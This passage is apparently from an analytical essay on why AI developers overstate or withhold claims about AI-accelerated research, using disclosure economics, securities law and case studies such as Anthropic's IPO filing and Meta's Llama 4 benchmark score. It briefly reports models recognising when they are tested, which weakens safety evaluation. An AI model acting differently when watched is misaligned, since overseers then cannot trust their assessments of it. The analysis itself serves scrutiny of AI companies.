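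A reputation for being ahead also helps with recruitment. AI companies go public partly to pay for researchers who demand multimillion-dollar offers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026). Researchers paid partly in shares have the same reason as investors to prefer the company that seems to be ahead. Customers want models that are both capable and trustworthy. Anthropic told investors it believes the market will reward reliable and secure AI. A developer that believes this has a reason to overstate its safety as well as its models' ability.

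In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, a leading company exaggerates the danger of AI so that governments pass rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, fits this view poorly because it exempts smaller developers from most of its duties. But a developer could still gain from a law that required its large competitors to adopt practices it already follows.

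### Why silence should give a company away

Two 1981 papers explain why hiding bad news should be hard. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* study sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it. The sellers may withhold information but can't lie. Both papers conclude that a sensible buyer will assume the worst about a seller who says nothing, and that sellers will therefore reveal what they know.

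Suppose AI companies' capability is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and investors value each company at the capability they believe it has. If every company stayed silent, investors would value each at the average, 50. Every company above 50 would then prove its capability to get a higher valuation. The remaining silent companies would average 25, so those between 25 and 50 would also disclose. The average would fall to 12.5, then to 6.25, in a process economists call unravelling, until only a company at 0 had nothing to gain by disclosing.

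Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly, for example because competitors learn from it. Suppose that disclosure costs 10 points. A company with capability *x* is then worth *x* − 10 if it discloses. If all companies below *x* stay silent, investors value each of them at the average of that group, *x*/2. The company at the cut-off does equally well either way:

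$$x - 10 = \frac{x}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 20$$

Companies worth less than 20 stay silent, and investors value them at 10. A company worth 15 would be worth only 5 after disclosing, so it stays silent, while a company worth 30 would still be worth 20, so it discloses. Investors can no longer treat silence as proof that a company has the lowest possible value, because a company worth 19 is silent too.

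Now suppose that the audience penalises capability. A regulator might impose stricter supervision on a company the more capable it believes the company's models to be. Companies with weak models now want to prove how weak they are, and the strongest stay silent. If every company above *y* is silent, the regulator assumes the average of that group, (*y* + 100)/2. A company that discloses bears a burden equal to its capability plus the cost of 10. At the cut-off the two burdens are equal:

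$$y + 10 = \frac{y + 100}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad y = 80$$

Companies that score above 80 stay silent, and the regulator treats them all as if they scored 90. A company that scores 95 would bear a burden of 105 if it disclosed its score. A company that scores 50 would bear a burden of 60, so it proves its score to avoid being treated as if it scored 90.

Silence can be a sign that a company is weak or that it is strong, depending on which audience worries it more. Meta, for example, has published little under its own name about how much of its AI research its models do. Outsiders who don't know which audience worries Meta more can't tell from this whether it is behind or hiding a breakthrough.

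These results depend on the strong assumptions that every disclosure is truthful and that the audience can verify it. The audience must also know how capability is distributed across companies, what a company loses by disclosing, what the company wants, and that it has measured its own capability. The audience can't verify Musk's claim that each Grok model builds the next, because a company with a capability of 15 could make that claim as easily as one with a capability of 95.

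Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), dropped the assumption that the audience knows the company has the information. Suppose disclosure is free and investors reward capability, but only half of the companies have measured theirs, and the others can't prove that they haven't. The silent group then contains all the companies that don't know their score, which average 50, and those that know it and find it too low to publish. A company at the cut-off *x* is worth exactly the average of this mixed group:

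$$x = \frac{0.5 \times 50 + 0.5 \times \frac{x}{100} \times \frac{x}{2}}{0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{x}{100}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 41$$

Companies that have measured their capability and found it below 41 can hide among those that haven't measured theirs. If the audience penalises capability, companies that have measured theirs at above about 59 can also hide this way. When four fifths of companies have measured their capability, the cut-off of 41 falls to about 31, so requiring companies to measure would reduce hiding even if they didn't have to publish the results.

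Dye's argument applies well to the acceleration factor. OpenAI hasn't published one, and outsiders don't know whether it has calculated one. Anthropic admitted in November that it had once failed to notice a significant acceleration in its own research. That admission makes it more believable that another developer doesn't know its own pace, and easier for one that does know to keep quiet.

### When investors and regulators hear the same statement

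A public statement reaches both audiences at once. Suppose each point of perceived capability still adds one point to a company's value through investors, but takes away half a point through the prospect of regulation. A company now gains only half a point for each point it proves, while disclosure still costs 10. The cut-off rises from 20 to 40:

$$0.5x - 10 = 0.5 \times \frac{x}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 40$$

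If regulation takes away between 0.8 and 1.2 points, the reward and penalty nearly cancel out, so no company gains enough to justify the cost of disclosing. If it takes away 1.5, the penalty clearly outweighs the reward, so companies below 60 disclose and those above 60 stay silent. Two audiences with opposite interests can therefore lead more companies to stay silent than either would alone. Silence then reveals less about a company's ability, because companies of very different ability stay silent.

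Regulators rarely react to each small increase in a reported figure. They set thresholds, as developers do in their own safety policies. A company just below a threshold can gain by proving that it is below while keeping the exact number private. Anthropic's statement in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", would do this. It could show investors progress while reassuring regulators.

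Developers can also tell each audience something different. Google's cautious safety report and Pichai's optimistic earnings call had roughly this effect, but both were public, and journalists compared them. A prospectus makes this even harder, because investors, regulators and rivals all read the same text, and buyers can sue if it misleads them.

### What the prospectuses contain

OpenAI announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus, which is still secret. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company said in a statement quoted in *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (Bonifacic, 2026). It added that some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it was focusing on safety. The company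 doesn't have to publish its prospectus until 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, so staying private also lets it put off its most detailed account of its risks.

Anthropic published its registration statement, known as an S-1, on 26 October. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, or more than 70,000 words according to IBTimes UK. The risk section in the filing from SpaceX, which owns xAI, is only 38 pages. Every warning also protects the company that issues it against later lawsuits, so a long risk section isn't necessarily candid.

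The filing does contain some uncomfortable statements about self-improvement. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned that models that help build later models could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". It also warned that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Wang and Soni report that, in the September draft, Anthropic called models' awareness of being tested "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It also acknowledged that it might discover some unexpected abilities only after they had caused significant safety incidents.

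Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity cases as examples of what can go wrong when AI acts autonomously, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. These cases were already public, so repeating them did the company little harm.

Some critics find the filing too alarming, and others find it too calm. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, in the newsletter thezvi, criticizes the company for playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. It describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as the core of the business plan and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Both criticisms can hold, because a filing can list enough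 risks to satisfy the lawyers and still present the same technology to investors as the reason the company will win.

On 2 November, Anthropic amended the filing to admit the missed acceleration and warn that it might soon meet its threshold. It also wrote that it was considering changing its safety policy to keep people in control of how it develops its most advanced models. According to the English summary in UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design new models safely without meaningful human oversight. The Chinese translation on 凤凰网 describes this as Anthropic's plan, which is closer to a promise than an expectation that could change after the next round of safety tests.

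Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November. Eight days later, it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). It had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). The declaration clearly didn't deter investors. The price doesn't show that they paid extra for it, though, because they were also responding to new financial results and strong demand for AI shares.

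The people who judged the threshold had a lot of money at stake. Amodei and McCandlish, whom NDTV identifies as the Responsible Scaling Officer, have the final say on risk assessments. Forbes estimates their wealth at the offer price at $19.8 billion and $20 billion, according to Financial Express, and most of it is presumably in Anthropic shares. If so, a 10% change in the share price would change each fortune by nearly $2 billion. This is a reason for outside review, but it is unclear which way the money would have influenced them, because a declaration could raise the share price by impressing investors or lower it by attracting regulation.

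Anthropic's outside shareholders have little power to demand more openness. thezvi explains that the founders together control a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters. The company's contractual obligations may have more influence on what it says. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the November amendment disclosed $895.4 billion of them. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September was about $35 billion, so it needs people to believe that its revenue will grow rapidly for many years.

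The National Law Review compares a company's confidential drafts with its public filing to see what changed under the SEC's questioning. Outsiders could do the same with Anthropic's passages on self-improvement to find out when each warning first appeared. The SEC normally publishes its correspondence with a company no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December. The letters may show whether Anthropic added the new passages on its own or at the SEC's request.

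### Liability for saying too much or too little

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement misstates a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. They can also sue over a missing fact if the law required it or if the text misleads without it. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If Anthropic had overstated its progress and its $83 shares turned out to be worth $70 as a result, the claims could reach $13 a share, or about $12.7 billion for the whole offering, which is far more than California could demand under SB 53.

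The SEC can also penalise exaggeration. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. Those claims concerned specific services, so the SEC could compare them with what the firms did. A vague statement about "RSI loops" would be much harder to prove false.

Companies can also break the law by hiding good news. The main tool is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which covers sellers of shares as well as buyers but requires proof of intent or serious recklessness. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company repeatedly denied that it was in merger talks. Shareholders who sold before the merger argued that the denials led them to sell too cheaply, and the Supreme Court ruled that such talks could be material even before the companies had agreed on a price. An AI company that publicly denied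 a breakthrough it knew about could face the same kind of claim from shareholders who sold.

In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure omissions. This distinction is close to the one between selective reporting and withholding. A listed developer that never mentions the pace of its research faces less legal risk under this provision than one that publishes only the reassuring half of an estimate.

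In a 2021 case about Alphabet, Google's parent company, a federal appeals court in California found that a company can mislead investors if the risk factors in its filings describe something as merely possible when it has already happened. Lawyers who had read that decision would have insisted that Anthropic correct its first public filing, which treated a missed acceleration as only a possibility.

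Legal caution therefore explains the new passages at least as well as marketing does. Anthropic put them among the risk factors, added that no existing model had crossed the threshold and admitted a failure of its own monitoring. A company that only wanted to excite investors would probably have left out the failure. But Anthropic also told investors in the same sentences that very capable models were on the way, so it could have had both motives.

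### An overstated benchmark

The clearest case of exaggeration involves a benchmark score, because outsiders could test the released model. On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone could download. Meta's launch post advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score put Meta near the top of the ranking, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version" that the public could not download.

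LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". When the site tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd. Meta's post had used the word "experimental", and the published score was true of the customized model, but readers would take it for the downloadable version's score. This was selective reporting rather than a plain falsehood. A Meta executive denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions.

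*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the Llama 4 release. Publishing only the best of many variants' scores inflates the result by chance, as the agents' reruns did in Epoch's test. If 27 equally good models' scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best will score about 20 points above their true level. Real variants also differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead may be genuine, but readers can't tell how much unless the company discloses how many variants it tested.

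Meta had strong reasons to want a high score, since it was competing for developers who could switch to another free model within a day. It also ran a high risk of exposure, because anyone could download Maverick and compare its performance with the score. Companies face much less risk when they exaggerate the role of AI in their own research, because outsiders cannot test the research process.

### Comparing the cases

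The table lists the main cases with the incentives that would explain them. A matching incentive shows only that a company had a motive.

| Case | Disclosed | Withheld or left out | Who could check | Incentives that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | Acceleration "not yet by a factor of 2" | Central estimate just below 2, and the company's doubts | METR | Avoiding alarm and the threshold |
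| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Factor of about 1.9, mostly due to AI | Most of the best evidence | METR, with Anthropic's data | Trade secrets; slowing competitors; avoiding scrutiny |
| Anthropic's share offering | Missed acceleration; threshold met | Dated internal forecasts | The SEC, and courts if investors sue | Valuation; fear of lawsuits |
| OpenAI's research intern | Usage and success rates | Any acceleration factor | OpenAI only | Valuation; recruitment; influence on policy |
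| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | The breach, to the victim, after at least 29 days | Internal discussion of the delay | Services Australia, in part | Avoiding alarm and liability |
| OpenAI and the German wiki | Nothing until outsiders published | When the company first knew | Anyone who found the wiki | Avoiding alarm |
| Google on Argon | No significant acceleration in the safety report; "acceleration because of RSI" on the call | Evidence for the claim on the call | Google only | Valuation on the call; avoiding alarm in the report |
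| Musk on Grok | Each model builds the next | Any figures | xAI only | Valuation; recruitment |
| Meta's Llama 4 | High score for a special version | Score of the public version | LMArena and anyone with the weights | Customers; reputation |

Meta's case is the easiest to explain. Wanting to look better explains its choice of version, and neither secrecy nor safety required it to advertise a model that people couldn't get. The August risk report also leaned fairly clearly toward understatement, because its public wording hid how close Anthropic was to its threshold. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to impress investors that month, publishing "roughly two" would have served it better.

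Anthropic's redactions fit several motives equally well. A company would remove the evidence of how it had sped up its research if it wanted to protect a valuable training method, feared helping reckless competitors, or had weaker evidence than its conclusion suggested. METR's access makes the last explanation somewhat less likely, but readers of the public version cannot tell the first two apart.

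The four-week delay over the Medicare portal is also ambiguous, because fear of bad publicity, legal caution or neglect could each explain the silence.

OpenAI's announcement on 17 November that it had classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement could have helped it raise money, since a model that speeds up research would interest investors. SmartAsset cites a Bloomberg report that the company had secured about $11 billion earlier that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and could still raise up to $9 billion more. But OpenAI's own policy required it to classify the model before release, and its staff may simply have followed the procedure.
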